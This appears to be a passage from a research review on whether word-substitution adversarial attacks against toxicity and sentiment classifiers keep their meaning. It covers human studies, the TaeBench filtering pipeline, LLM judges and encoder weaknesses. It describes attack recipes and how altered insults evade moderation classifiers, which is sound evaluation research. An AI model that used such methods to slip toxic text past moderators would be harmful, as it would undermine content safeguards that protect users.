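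Part-of-speech checks don't help, because opposites usually share a part of speech. Limiting the number of changed words doesn't help much either, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. In their survey of altered reviews, Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether readers gave the text its original label. Texts with more changes did look more suspicious and were less clear, so a limit does improve readability.

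These checks share a weakness, so a word pair that passes one is likely to pass the others, and combining them adds less protection than might be expected from their number. For example, "good" and "bad" are both adjectives and occur in the same contexts, and swapping one for the other keeps the sentence grammatical and barely changes the encoder's output.

Herel and colleagues tried to repair the encoder by training it on labelled text. Their Semantics-Preserving Encoder takes N classifiers, each trained on a different labelled dataset, and averages the vectors that they produce for a sentence S:

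e(S) = (1/N) · Σ Cₖ(S),

where Cₖ(S) is the vector from classifier k. The cosine of the angle between the vectors of the seed and the altered text then serves as the similarity score. A classifier that has to separate good reviews from bad ones learns to keep "good" and "bad" apart, and the new encoder scores that pair at 0.63 and the "tasty" pair at 0.95. The team trained more than 40 classifiers and kept the seven that together did best on 400 sentence pairs that people had judged for Morris and colleagues' study.

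### What readers made of altered reviews

Most of the larger human studies cover sentiment (whether a review is positive or negative), not toxicity. But they test many of the same recipes, and the search works the same way, so they are useful evidence of how often altered text is invalid.

Morris and colleagues drew 100 successful examples for each combination of recipe and dataset and had ten crowd workers judge each one. The workers saw the seed and the altered text side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 out of 5 and GeneticAttack averaged 2.70, both well below the required 4. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer.

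LanguageTool also found more grammatical errors in the altered text than in the seed for 50% of TextFooler's output and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "can't compares".

Workers tested on single-sentence movie reviews distinguished TextFooler's altered versions from unaltered ones with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They mistook 43% of the altered sentences for real ones and 19% of the real sentences for altered ones.

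The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues was bigger, with 378 participants and nine word-replacement recipes. The reviews were at most 50 words long. Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time and without the seeds. They labelled each as positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later in the survey, they compared altered reviews with their seeds.

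| Recipe | Readers gave the seed's label | Readers suspected alteration | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
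| All nine | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.78% | 21.43% | n/a |

Overall, readers gave altered reviews the expected label 71.86% of the time. Because readers also disagreed with the stored label on 11% of the unaltered reviews, the gap of 17 percentage points is a better guide to how many reviews the alterations spoiled than the 28% disagreement on altered reviews. The estimate depends on how the reviews were spoiled. If every spoiled review became a clear case of the opposite sentiment, about 22% of the reviews would have to be spoiled to produce the gap. If the spoiled reviews became so ambiguous that readers guessed, the figure would be about 44%.

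The differences between recipes matter more than the average. For four of the nine, readers' labels did not differ significantly from those for unaltered reviews. With BAE and CLARE, readers did little better than chance. Both recipes take their substitutes from a masked language model, as does BERT-Attack, whose output readers also labeled significantly less accurately than unaltered text. CLARE shows the weakness of such models most clearly, because its text often lost the original sentiment without becoming ungrammatical. When readers compared its output with the seeds, they saw new grammar errors in only 16.4% of cases, the lowest rate of the nine.

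Unnatural text was a more general problem. Readers suspected that 60.33% of the altered reviews had been tampered with, and they suspected even the output of FGA, the least suspicious recipe, more than twice as often as unaltered text. Readers who suspected a review also identified 45% of the changed words.

These defects had gone largely unnoticed partly because few people had checked the examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed the papers that introduced the attacks and found that three included no human evaluation. Several others used six evaluators or fewer, and the TextFooler paper used two.

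Researchers' papers compared recipes by attack success rate, which also favoured loose constraints. TextFooler's published rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but Morris and colleagues attributed the difference to TextFooler's more lenient constraints rather than a better search method. When they ran both search methods under TextFooler's constraints, the genetic algorithm had the higher success rate, 95.0% to 91.1%. Tightening the thresholds to match human judgement lowered TextFooler's success rate by more than 70 percentage points.

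### What the 90% figure for AdvGLUE means

Around 90% of the adversarial examples generated for AdvGLUE, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, either changed the original meaning or misled human annotators, according to the paper's abstract. Wang and colleagues applied 14 attack methods to tasks such as classifying sentiment, detecting duplicate questions and judging logical inference between sentences, but not to toxicity.

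Their own breakdown does not support that description. For attacks that change words in movie-review sentences, they automatically discarded 62% of the examples because the text fooled one model but not two others, and another 16%, mostly because the attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Nobody had read any of these examples, and a text that fails to fool a second model can still be valid.

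Crowd workers saw only the remaining 22%. Five qualified workers labelled each text, and the team kept it if at least four agreed and their label matched the seed's. The team discarded 53% of these texts, and between 58% and 71% on the other tasks. These rates are the ones to compare with other human studies, and they are still high.

Some of the rejections would have happened without any attack. Individual workers labelled ordinary movie-review sentences correctly 89.2% of the time. If their errors were independent, about 9% of unaltered sentences would also fail to get four correct labels out of five. The automatic step, which required a text to fool three models, may also have raised the rejection rate. If a substitution reverses the meaning of a review, every good model should give it the new label, so this requirement may favour texts whose meaning has changed over real adversarial examples.

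The same breakdown shows that the share of invalid examples depends heavily on the type of change. On movie-review sentences, the workers' answers eliminated 63% of the TextFooler examples they saw but only 22% of those from TextBugger, which Wang and colleagues used to introduce typing errors. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' ratings, open disguises kept far more of the harmful meaning than TextFooler's substitutes.

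### Offensive and hateful text

Herel and colleagues studied the problem because of hate speech, and two of their four datasets consist of tweets that people had labelled for offensive language or hate speech. The other two contain film and business reviews. The team attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset and showed up to 100 successful results per dataset and method to five annotators, all native English speakers or certified at the highest level of English. The annotators scored how similar the original and altered texts were in meaning, from 1 to 4, and were told to ignore typing and grammar errors. The meaning counted as preserved if the average score was 2.5 or more.

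The paper reports an estimated "real" success rate, which counts only the successes that preserve the meaning. Dividing it by the ordinary success rate gives the share of successes that the annotators accepted.

| Dataset | Accepted with the Universal Sentence Encoder | Accepted with Herel and colleagues' encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 27% | 45% |
| Hate speech tweets | 39% | 70% |
| Film reviews | 43% | 69% |
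| Business reviews (Yelp) | 8% | 42% |

All these figures are for TextFooler. Herel and colleagues conclude that up to 70% of adversarial examples should be discarded. That is close to the 73% that annotators rejected for offensive tweets, but well below the 92% they rejected for Yelp. The true share of invalid examples could be even higher, because annotators were asked whether the meaning was "similar", the wording that Morris and colleagues warn against.

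The new encoder helped on every dataset, but more than half of the altered offensive tweets still failed. The largest gain was on Yelp reviews, which one of the encoder's seven classifiers was trained on. None of the seven was trained on toxic text. The approach therefore seems to work best when the classifiers' training labels match the property the altered text must preserve.

The results for tweets do not show how many texts lost their toxicity. Annotators compared meanings, and a tweet can change meaning and still be offensive, as the "crook" example did. Herel and colleagues also do not mention restricting the seeds to offensive tweets, so some successful attacks may have started from harmless ones.

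In a study closer to toxicity, Shen and colleagues started with hateful texts that language models had written and that all three classifiers (Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service and an open model called TweetHate) had caught. For the quality check, three of the researchers labelled 450 texts, 30 for each combination of attack and classifier. A text passed if it was still hateful and still targeted the same group.

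For the four attacks that change words or characters, between 71.4% and 100% of the texts passed, depending on the attack and the classifier. Each percentage is based on at most 30 texts. Several of the percentages can't come from exactly 30 texts, so the team probably counted only successful attacks. A ten-point difference between two attacks therefore amounts to two or three texts.

The fifth attack had a language model paraphrase the whole text, with an instruction to keep the original meaning. It fooled the classifiers in 82% to 94% of attempts, but only 34.8% to 44.4% of its output passed, so more than half of those successes were false by the researchers' standard. The sentence encoder would have given some warning here, because it can detect a rewritten passage much more easily than a reversed word. The paraphrases had an average similarity to their seeds of 0.54 to 0.59, compared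 with 0.79 to 0.92 for the other attacks.

A text that no longer names the group it attacked would fail this check even if it were still abusive, because Shen and colleagues' definition of hate speech requires an attack on people for who they are. Such a text could still be toxic, so the check probably understates how much of the output would be valid for testing a toxicity classifier.

### Why the estimates differ, and why TaeBench's raw pool is mostly toxic

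All these studies tested TextFooler, and the share of its output that they found acceptable ranges from 8% to 93%.

| Study | Text | What readers had to confirm | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Short reviews | Same sentiment label as the seed | 86% |
| Shen and colleagues | Machine-written hate speech | Still hateful, same target group | 73% to 93% |
| Wang and colleagues | Movie-review sentences that fooled three models | Same sentiment label, with four of five workers agreeing | 37% |
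| Herel and colleagues | Offensive tweets | Similar meaning | 27% |
| Herel and colleagues | Yelp reviews | Similar meaning | 8% |

Much of the difference comes from whether the question is about a text's label or its meaning. A text keeps its label far more easily than its meaning, because thousands of different sentences share the label "negative" or "hateful". The selection and length of the texts also matter. A recipe can make many substitutions in a long Yelp review, and each one may change the meaning even if the reviewer's overall opinion remains obvious.

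This explains most of an apparent contradiction with TaeBench. Zhu and colleagues found that about 88.5% of their unfiltered pool was still toxic, but they did not require the texts to keep their seeds' meaning. Many of those texts would presumably fail the comparison that Herel and colleagues' annotators made.

Some seeds also contain several toxic words. In the invented comment "Only an idiot would post such stupid garbage", a recipe might replace "idiot" and lower the score to just below the threshold. The search then stops, leaving "stupid garbage" in the text. A reader can still easily see the insult, so the classifier has made a real mistake.

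The weakness of the target models probably also helped keep the examples toxic. ToxicTrap succeeded in about 99% of its attacks on the classifiers for Jigsaw comments, usually after changing a small share of the words. When a search succeeds that quickly, it is less likely to remove all of a comment's toxicity. In the calculation above, m was therefore high, and real mistakes outnumbered false ones. The 88.5% figure applies to attacks on classifiers of that generation, and the same recipes would probably produce a lower share of toxic text against a stronger target.

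The remaining 11.5% is also a bigger problem than it seems. Suppose someone used such a pool, unfiltered, to test a moderator that misses 5% of toxic texts and correctly passes 90% of harmless ones. About 70% of the moderator's apparent failures would be correct decisions, by the formula above.

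## How does an automated filter work, step by step?

Some adversarial texts have lost their toxicity or read badly. To keep them out of a test set, a developer can tighten the constraints during the search, so that the recipe rejects a bad candidate and tries another, or use a filter to discard bad texts after the search. Both methods can use the same checks, but a constraint has to be fast because it runs on every candidate, often dozens of times for one seed. A filter runs once per finished text, so it can use a slower, more capable model, but it doesn't replace the texts it rejects.

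### Stricter constraints during the search

Morris and colleagues took the first approach with TFAdjusted, a version of TextFooler that keeps the search method and changes only the constraints. TFAdjusted raises the minimum word-embedding similarity between a substitute and the original word from 0.5 to 0.9. It also requires a similarity of at least 0.98 between the whole altered text and the seed, measured with a BERT-based sentence encoder, and uses LanguageTool to reject any substitution that introduces a grammatical error. All three checks apply at every step of the search.

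The team used human ratings to set the two similarity thresholds. Crowd workers saw pairs of words and rated how strongly they agreed that replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on these ratings, the team set the word threshold at 0.9. It then generated texts at five sentence thresholds, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. At 0.98, workers agreed on average that the altered text kept its meaning. A recipe for toxic text would need new thresholds, based on whether people still find the text toxic.

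The table compares the two recipes on three sets of reviews. It also gives TFAdjusted's success rate after the team removed one constraint at a time.

| | IMDB film reviews | Single-sentence film reviews (MR) | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, TextFooler | 85.0% | 86.6% | 93.2% |
| Attack success, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| TFAdjusted without the word threshold | 87.1% | 52.9% | 74.6% |
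| TFAdjusted without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 28.7% | 22.9% |
| TFAdjusted without the grammar check | 15.0% | 11.6% | 5.8% |
| Meaning preserved (1 to 5), TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.37 | 3.05 |
| Meaning preserved (1 to 5), TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 4.18 | 3.94 |

The stricter constraints raised the ratings for meaning to about the required 4, but most attacks now failed. In ten randomly chosen attempts on MR, TextFooler succeeded nine times and TFAdjusted once. In the one review that both recipes altered successfully, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", while TFAdjusted changed it to "some clever traits".

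The word threshold blocked by far the most attacks. Removing it while keeping the sentence and grammar checks raised the attack success rate to 87.1% on IMDB, slightly above TextFooler's own rate, but to only 52.9% on single-sentence reviews. Length probably explains the difference, because one new word moves the encoder's vector less in a long review than in a twenty-word sentence. A recipe for long comments therefore can't rely on a sentence encoder alone.

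Removing the grammar check changed the attack success rate by about one percentage point or less. The effect was small even though LanguageTool found new errors in 52.8% of TextFooler's IMDB texts, probably because the strict word threshold excludes most of the substitutes that cause those errors. The experiment measures only how often attacks succeed, so it can't show how many of the texts that each constraint blocked were actually bad.

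A more thorough search recovered few of the lost attacks, because few substitutions can satisfy constraints this strict. Under the same constraints, a genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% of MR reviews and used over 4,400 queries per attack, while greedy search succeeded on 10.6% and used 27.

### Valid texts that strict constraints lose

Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are relatively robust to synonym attacks when the altered text has to keep its meaning and grammar. This follows only if the strict constraints reject few valid texts, and the results of Herel and colleagues suggest that they reject many. Herel and colleagues ran both recipes on tweets, with the Universal Sentence Encoder and with their own Semantics-Preserving Encoder, and had annotators check the successful attacks. The percentages below are shares of all attempted attacks.

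| Recipe and encoder | Offensive tweets: succeeded | Offensive tweets: succeeded and kept the meaning | Hate speech tweets: succeeded | Hate speech tweets: succeeded and kept the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, Universal Sentence Encoder | 75.4% | 20.4% | 69.1% | 27.0% |
| TextFooler, Semantics-Preserving Encoder | 68.3% | 30.7% | 65.6% | 45.9% |
| TFAdjusted, Universal Sentence Encoder | 1.0% | too few to rate | 2.6% | 2.4% |
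| TFAdjusted, Semantics-Preserving Encoder | 11.7% | 9.1% | 10.8% | 9.8% |

Annotators accepted about 9 of every 12 successes that TFAdjusted produced with the better encoder on offensive tweets. TextFooler with the ordinary encoder found more than twice as many acceptable texts from the same number of attempts, but it also produced 55 bad ones per 100 attempts. On single-sentence film reviews, TextFooler found acceptable texts for 41.5% of the seeds, about four times TFAdjusted's overall success rate in the earlier study. Part of that gap reflects Herel and colleagues' more lenient standard for preserved meaning. The attacks also targeted different models.

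These figures are the main argument for filtering afterwards. A loose recipe finds more valid texts than a strict one, so a developer who can pick out the valid texts ends up with a larger set. But a loose recipe also produces many more invalid texts, which makes the sorting harder.

### How TaeBench's raw pool came about

Zhu and colleagues filter the texts after generating them. They ran 25 recipes against three proxy classifiers, which are their own models standing in for the moderators the texts will later test. Two are DistilBERT models trained on Jigsaw comments, one with two labels and one with several. The third is a BERT model trained on the tweets.

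Twenty of the recipes are variants of ToxicTrap, and together they contributed 623,548 texts, about two-thirds of the pool. The other five are TextFooler, PWWS, TextBugger, DeepWordBug and A2T, all adapted to the toxicity goal. A2T is a word-replacement recipe designed for adversarial training.

None of these recipes is as strict as TFAdjusted, and some are very loose. The only special constraint in PWWS is a rule against replacing function words. DeepWordBug allows an edit distance of up to 29 characters, enough to replace all of "Because Sword is an imbecile!"

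Before filtering, the team set aside about 3,400 texts for each of two annotation tasks, naturalness and toxicity, and used the labels to train two of the filter models. The remaining pool contained 936,742 texts.

### The four filters

The table shows how the pool changes through the pipeline. The last two columns come from human ratings of 200 randomly chosen texts at each stage, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

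| Stage | Texts remaining | Removed at this step | Rated toxic | Rated natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 936,742 | n/a | 88.53% | 79.63% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 49.3% | 88.78% | 81.63% |
| Grammar check | 425,048 | 10.6% | 88.71% | 80.90% |
| Naturalness classifier | 401,782 | 5.5% | 87.97% | 85.25% |
| Toxicity filter (TaeBench) | 264,672 | 34.1% | 94.17% | 85.99% |

Exact duplicates account for the largest loss, 461,494 texts. Many ToxicTrap variants differ in only one component, such as whether they check the part of speech. If the first substitution changes the label, these variants produce the same sentence, so several could turn "imbecile" into "knucklehead". Attacks on the two Jigsaw classifiers also started from the same comments. The share of duplicates was highest among tweets, at 58%, possibly because short texts have fewer words to change.

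Removing duplicates prevents a text that ten recipes produced from counting ten times in an attack success rate. It hardly changed the rated quality, and there was no reason to expect it to. Exact matching still leaves near-duplicates, such as two versions of a comment that differ by one word. If all the Jigsaw texts in TaeBench's test portion come from the 8,909 toxic test comments, there are on average more than four texts per comment. A moderator's results on these texts are therefore not independent, and the set is less informative than its size suggests.

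The grammar check did not raise naturalness ratings, probably because many of the texts that LanguageTool removed would have passed as natural under the annotation guidelines, which accept the grammar of internet forums. The check also seems to miss some errors, since Zhu and colleagues present "Because Sword is an knucklehead!" as a text that the pipeline should keep.

TFAdjusted uses the program to reject errors that a substitution introduces. Zhu and colleagues describe using it to check only the altered text, which would also remove texts for the original commenter's mistakes.

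The third filter is TDA-BERT, an acceptability classifier that the team retrained on its own naturalness labels. It removed 23,266 texts, and the share rated natural rose from 80.90% to 85.25%. If every removed text had been unnatural, the share would have risen only slightly more, to 85.6%. The classifier makes too many errors for such near-perfect accuracy to be likely, so part of the increase is probably sampling error.

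The last filter checks whether a text is still toxic and keeps it only if two models both classify it as toxic. The first is Mistral-7B, a small general-purpose language model from 2023, used as an LLM judge. Its prompt presents the task as reading comprehension and gives five sample passages with correct answers (5-shot prompting), followed by the new passage. The second is ToxiGen-RoBERTa, a classifier that its developers trained on machine-generated hate speech and that Zhu and colleagues retrained on their own toxicity labels.

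The two models use different definitions of toxicity. Mistral is prompted to judge whether a text is rude. The other model was trained on labels from annotators who followed a broader definition that includes sexually explicit material, threats and propaganda. Their guidelines count even a polite request for sex advice as toxic. Mistral should answer "no" to such a request, and a single "no" removes the text, so TaeBench probably contains few texts that are toxic without being rude.

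This last step is the only one that clearly changed the share of toxic texts, raising it from 87.97% to 94.17%. The two-vote requirement is strict, and it discarded 137,110 texts. Based on the rated shares, about 104,000 of them were toxic, or roughly three for every harmless text removed. A large raw pool leaves enough texts despite this loss, but removing so many toxic texts could skew the set if they differ from the ones that remain.

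Each filter evaluates each text independently of the other texts, so the order of the filters affects the counts in the table but not the finished set, apart from any randomness in Mistral's answers. A text that has poor grammar and is no longer toxic counts as a grammar loss only because LanguageTool checks it first. The 10.6% and the 34.1% therefore don't measure how common each defect was in the raw pool. The order also saves computation, because Mistral, by far the largest model in the pipeline, processed 401,782 texts instead of 936,742.

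### Benign adversarial examples and TaeBench+

Zhu and colleagues used the same recipes and filters for benign adversarial examples, but they reversed the attack's goal and had the last filter keep texts labelled benign.

| Stage | Texts remaining | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 102,667 | n/a |
| Duplicates removed | 60,156 | 41.4% |
| Grammar check | 50,035 | 16.8% |
| Naturalness classifier | 40,386 | 19.3% |
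| Toxicity filter, keeping benign texts | 4,193 | 89.6% |

Only about 4% of the raw texts survive, compared with 28% in the toxic pipeline, and the last filter accounts for most of the difference. The cause is probably the same shortcut that spoils toxic examples. The easiest way for a search to raise a harmless text's toxicity score is to make the text toxic, for instance by replacing "angel" with "idiot" in "You are such an angel". A classifier that flags the new text is correct, so the text is not a false alarm. Some rejected texts may still have been harmless, because wording that misled the proxy classifiers could also mislead the filter models.

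In the toxic pipeline, a text needs two toxic votes to stay, but Zhu and colleagues do not say whether a benign example needs two benign votes or only one to pass the last step. If it needs two, both pipelines would discard texts that the models label differently. A one-vote rule could let a text that one model labels toxic enter the set as harmless. They also report no human ratings for the benign pipeline, so it is unknown how many of the 4,193 texts a reader would find harmless.

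Adding these texts to TaeBench gives TaeBench+, which contains about 269,000 texts, only 1.6% of them benign. The test portion has 1,575 benign examples from Jigsaw comments and 126 from tweets, so any result on these tweets is based on very few examples.

### Generation time and the case for a stored set

Zhu and colleagues timed the 20 ToxicTrap recipes on the test seeds, running each recipe on one Nvidia V100 GPU and eight CPUs.

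| Proxy classifier | Hours for toxic seeds | Hours for benign seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, toxic or benign | 29.9 | 405.7 |
| Jigsaw, several labels | 35.6 | 321.7 |
| Tweets, three classes | 6.6 | 15.8 |

The toxic seeds took about 72 hours in total and the benign ones about 743. Running the other five recipes and the training seeds would add to both figures. The actual time may also be much longer, because the paper calls these figures totals in one place and an average in another. If they are averages per recipe, running all 20 recipes would take 20 times as long.

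For Jigsaw, the benign attacks took so long mainly because the test comments include roughly twenty harmless seeds for every toxic one. The number of seeds doesn't explain the result for the tweets, where harmless seeds are a small minority but still took more than twice as long as toxic ones. That result fits the remark in the paper that benign adversarial examples seem harder to find. Few of them survive the filters, either. The test portion of TaeBench+ contains 1,701 benign examples and 54,528 toxic ones, although the benign searches ran for about ten times as long.

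Once one team has generated and stored the texts, anyone can test a new moderator by submitting each text once, without running the attack software. TaeBench also includes each text's seed and the recipe that produced it, including the transformation and constraints, so a developer can, for example, test misspellings separately from synonyms. But the stored texts exploit the weaknesses of three small proxy classifiers, and a new moderator may have other weaknesses that only a new search would find.

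### Newer judges and encoders

More recent work replaces the similarity threshold with an LLM judge. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) use a large language model to score how similar an altered text is in meaning to its seed, from 1 to 10, and accept the text only if it scores above a cutoff. To justify this, they give the example of two sentences, one calling a project a complete success and the other a complete failure. The Universal Sentence Encoder gave the pair a similarity of 0.82, and BERTScore, which compares texts through BERT's vectors for their words, gave it 0.96. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored it 1 out of 10.

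The cutoff score should suit the model that acts as judge. Llama-3-70B gave dissimilar pairs a 1 or 2 and similar pairs at least a 6, with no scores in between, so the team set Llama's cutoff at 6. It chose 7 for GPT-4o, whose scores were more stable. Llama also gave high scores to some texts that contained only fragments of the original, so the team recommends GPT-4o as the judge.

Even a better judge of meaning doesn't establish that a text is toxic. Sultana and colleagues read the accepted versions of hateful and toxic comments and found that many seemed less aggressive than the originals. "Please stop talking about the budget" has the same problem. A pipeline using such a judge for toxic text would still need a separate toxicity check like the one in TaeBench.

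A detailed rubric can make the judge's task more specific. The judge in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares altered questions with their originals. Two questions count as equivalent only if each entails the other, the altered one omits no key information and adds nothing irrelevant, and both have the same correct answer. The last condition is similar to requiring that an altered text keep its correct label. A rubric for toxic text could replace it with a stated definition of toxicity.

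Sentence encoders remain useful inside the search, where running a large language model on every candidate would be slow and expensive. The Semantics-Preserving Encoder suits this role because its seven classifiers are very small, and it made TextFooler slightly faster on the tweets. Its quality depends heavily on what those classifiers learned. Herel and colleagues found that adding more classifiers made the encoder worse. One they left out had learned to tell formal English from slang, a task where the difference between "good" and "bad" doesn't matter.

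Newer general-purpose encoders still have trouble with opposites. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tested many of them on sentences with controlled changes of meaning and found that antonyms and negation misled them far more often than replacing a word with a more general one did. The encoder that ranked best among small models on MTEB, a widely used leaderboard, came only 20th in this test. A developer choosing an encoder for a filter should therefore test it on the kinds of word swaps the recipes make.

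A small amount of well-chosen training data can help considerably. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) tested recent encoders on a benchmark of negation and antonyms, where they averaged about 59% and guessing would score 33%. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and learned new weights for the numbers in their vectors. Weights learned from sentence pairs with simple negation raised accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points on average, while weights learned from 200 examples that apparently included antonyms raised it to about 74%. An encoder for toxic text would presumably need examples in which a harmless or milder word replaces an insult.

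## Can a model be trusted to judge text built to fool models?

Every text in TaeBench's raw pool is there because it fooled a proxy toxicity classifier. The last step of the pipeline uses two more toxicity models to decide which of these texts are really toxic. If an altered insult also fools one of these models, the pipeline treats it as harmless and discards it. A developer testing a moderator needs insults that fool several models, but the more models an insult fools, the more likely the filter is to discard it.

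Zhu and colleagues have reason to expect such errors. Their benchmark relies on transfer attacks, which work because classifiers make many of the same mistakes, and the filter models are classifiers too. Before the team retrained ToxiGen-RoBERTa, one of the two filter models, it caught only 56% of the toxic texts in a sample of attack output, although none of the attacks had targeted it. Some of those misses may be unrelated to the attacks, because its developers trained it on hate speech rather than ordinary insults.

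The circularity also distorts comparisons between moderators. TaeBench contains only texts that the retrained ToxiGen-RoBERTa labels toxic, so the attack success rate against that model would be 0%, whatever its real weaknesses. A moderator that closely resembles either filter model probably has a similar but smaller advantage.

Human ratings solve part of the problem. Annotators judged about 94% of a sample from the finished set to be toxic, and that figure doesn't depend on the filter models. But Zhu and colleagues report no ratings of the texts that the filter removed, so readers can only estimate how many valid examples were lost.

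### How many toxic texts the filter discards

Each estimate below is the published number of texts before or after the toxicity filter, multiplied by the share that annotators rated toxic at that point. Zhu and colleagues do not make this calculation.

| | Toxic (estimate) | Not toxic (estimate) | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toxicity filter | 353,000 | 48,000 | 401,782 |
| After the toxicity filter | 249,000 | 15,000 | 264,672 |
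| Removed | 104,000 | 33,000 | 137,110 |
| Share removed | 29% | 68% | 34% |

The filter therefore discarded about 29% of the toxic texts in order to remove about 68% of the harmless ones.

Both percentages come from small samples of about 200 texts each. If these were simple random samples, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 25% to 34% for the toxic texts and about 37% to 84% for the harmless ones. The true intervals may be wider. A share of exactly 200 texts must be a multiple of 0.5%, but none of the published shares is, so the team may have left out or weighted some texts.

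The estimate of how many toxic texts were lost is much more certain than the other estimate, because the filter removed far more texts than there were harmless texts in total. Even if it had caught all 48,000 harmless texts, the other 89,000 it removed would have been toxic, and those make up 25% of all the toxic texts.

The discarded toxic texts are unlikely to be a random selection, since at least one filter model labeled each of them "not toxic". They are probably harder for other moderators to catch as well. Suppose a moderator misses 20% of the toxic texts that survive the filter and 50% of those the filter discarded. It would miss about 29% of all the toxic texts, but a test on the surviving ones would show a miss rate of only 20%.

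The filter removed 37% of the texts generated against the two-label Jigsaw classifier, 30% of those generated against the multilabel one and 29% of those generated from tweets. The low figure for tweets may come from their vocabulary. Davidson and colleagues found the tweets by searching for terms from a lexicon, so after a recipe has changed one word, the text may still contain another slur or curse word that a filter model can recognise. If so, the filter is more likely to keep texts whose toxicity is still easy to see. But the tweets may simply have lost their toxicity less often, which the published ratings can't rule out because they don't separate the three groups.

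### Why a high F1 score says little here

Zhu and colleagues report high F1 scores for the two filter models that they retrained, 93.8% for toxicity and 88.9% for naturalness. F1 combines precision P, the share of the texts a model labels positive that really are positive, with recall R, the share of the positive texts that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

"Positive" means toxic for one model and natural for the other. Now consider a rule that labels every text positive without reading it. The rule finds all the positive texts, so R = 1, and its precision is simply p, the share of positive texts in the data. Its score is

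F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

Annotators rated 88.5% of the raw pool toxic and 79.6% natural. If the test data had the same shares, a rule that labeled every text toxic and natural would score almost exactly as well as the retrained models.

| | Toxicity model | Naturalness model |
|---|---|---|
| F1, as reported | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| F1 of labelling everything positive | 93.9% | 88.7% |
| Precision, calculated from F1 and recall | 94.8% | 86.0% |
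| Precision of labelling everything positive | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| AUC, as reported | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| AUC of a model that guesses | 50% | 50% |

The models are more useful than the rule, although this isn't clear from their F1 scores. Both models' precision is about six percentage points higher than the rule's. AUC is a better measure of the difference because it doesn't depend on how common positive texts are. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one positive and one negative text, that a model ranks in the right order. The toxicity model ranks more than one pair in six in the wrong order, which is far better than chance but not good enough to rely on the model alone to decide which texts are toxic.

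The F1 scores also make the retraining look more effective than it was. The toxicity model's F1 rose from 70.7% to 93.8%, while its AUC rose from 75.2% to 82.5% and its precision, again calculated, fell slightly from 95.7% to 94.8%. Much of the gain in F1 came from the model labelling more texts toxic, which raised its recall from 56% to 93%. Zhu and colleagues describe the rise in the naturalness model's F1 from 70.5% to 88.9% as an 18% improvement, but accepting every text as natural would have raised it by about as much.

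The test data were probably also easier to classify than the pool. The team collected about 3,400 texts for each annotation task and removed those labelled "unsure" before training and testing the models. About 3,200 texts remained for toxicity and 2,963 for naturalness, so annotators may have been unsure about roughly 6% and 13% of the texts, respectively. Similar texts stayed in the main pool, where the filter models had to label them.

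Zhu and colleagues report that Mistral, the LLM judge, had an accuracy of 76%, but they give no other metric and don't describe the test data. If the test data resembled the raw pool, that would be worse than calling every text toxic, which would be right 88.5% of the time. It would be well above the 50% expected from guessing if the test set had equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts.

### Second-order adversarial examples

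A model that checks validity can also go wrong in the other direction and let bad examples in. John Morris described this problem in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, which deals with similarity models used as constraints during the search. Such an attack succeeds when

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and S(x, x′) ≥ ε,

where F is the classifier under attack, S is the similarity model and ε is the minimum similarity. When both conditions hold, researchers have usually blamed F. Morris calls x′ a first-order adversarial example if S is right to accept it and it fools F. If x′ changes the meaning and S accepts it anyway, it is a second-order adversarial example, because the model it fools is S.

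One of Morris's examples uses a classifier that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The premise is "Two bearded men sit side by side", and the attack changes the second sentence from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The classifier correctly changes its answer from "entailment" to "contradiction". But the Universal Sentence Encoder scores the two versions 0.93 for similarity, so the attack counts this change as a mistake.

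To find out how common such errors are, Morris attacked the similarity models directly. This attack replaced at least three words in a sentence with antonyms and succeeded if the similarity score stayed above the minimum. For comparison, an ordinary attack used synonyms to fool nine classifiers under the same similarity constraint. It found examples more than twice as often, so Morris concludes that most adversarial examples are probably first-order.

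That conclusion may be too favourable to the similarity models. A single antonym can reverse a sentence, so requiring three made the direct attack harder than it had to be. Morris also counted every success of the ordinary attack as first-order without having people check whether the meaning had survived. Human studies like those Herel and colleagues ran on tweets suggest that the meaning often would not have survived.

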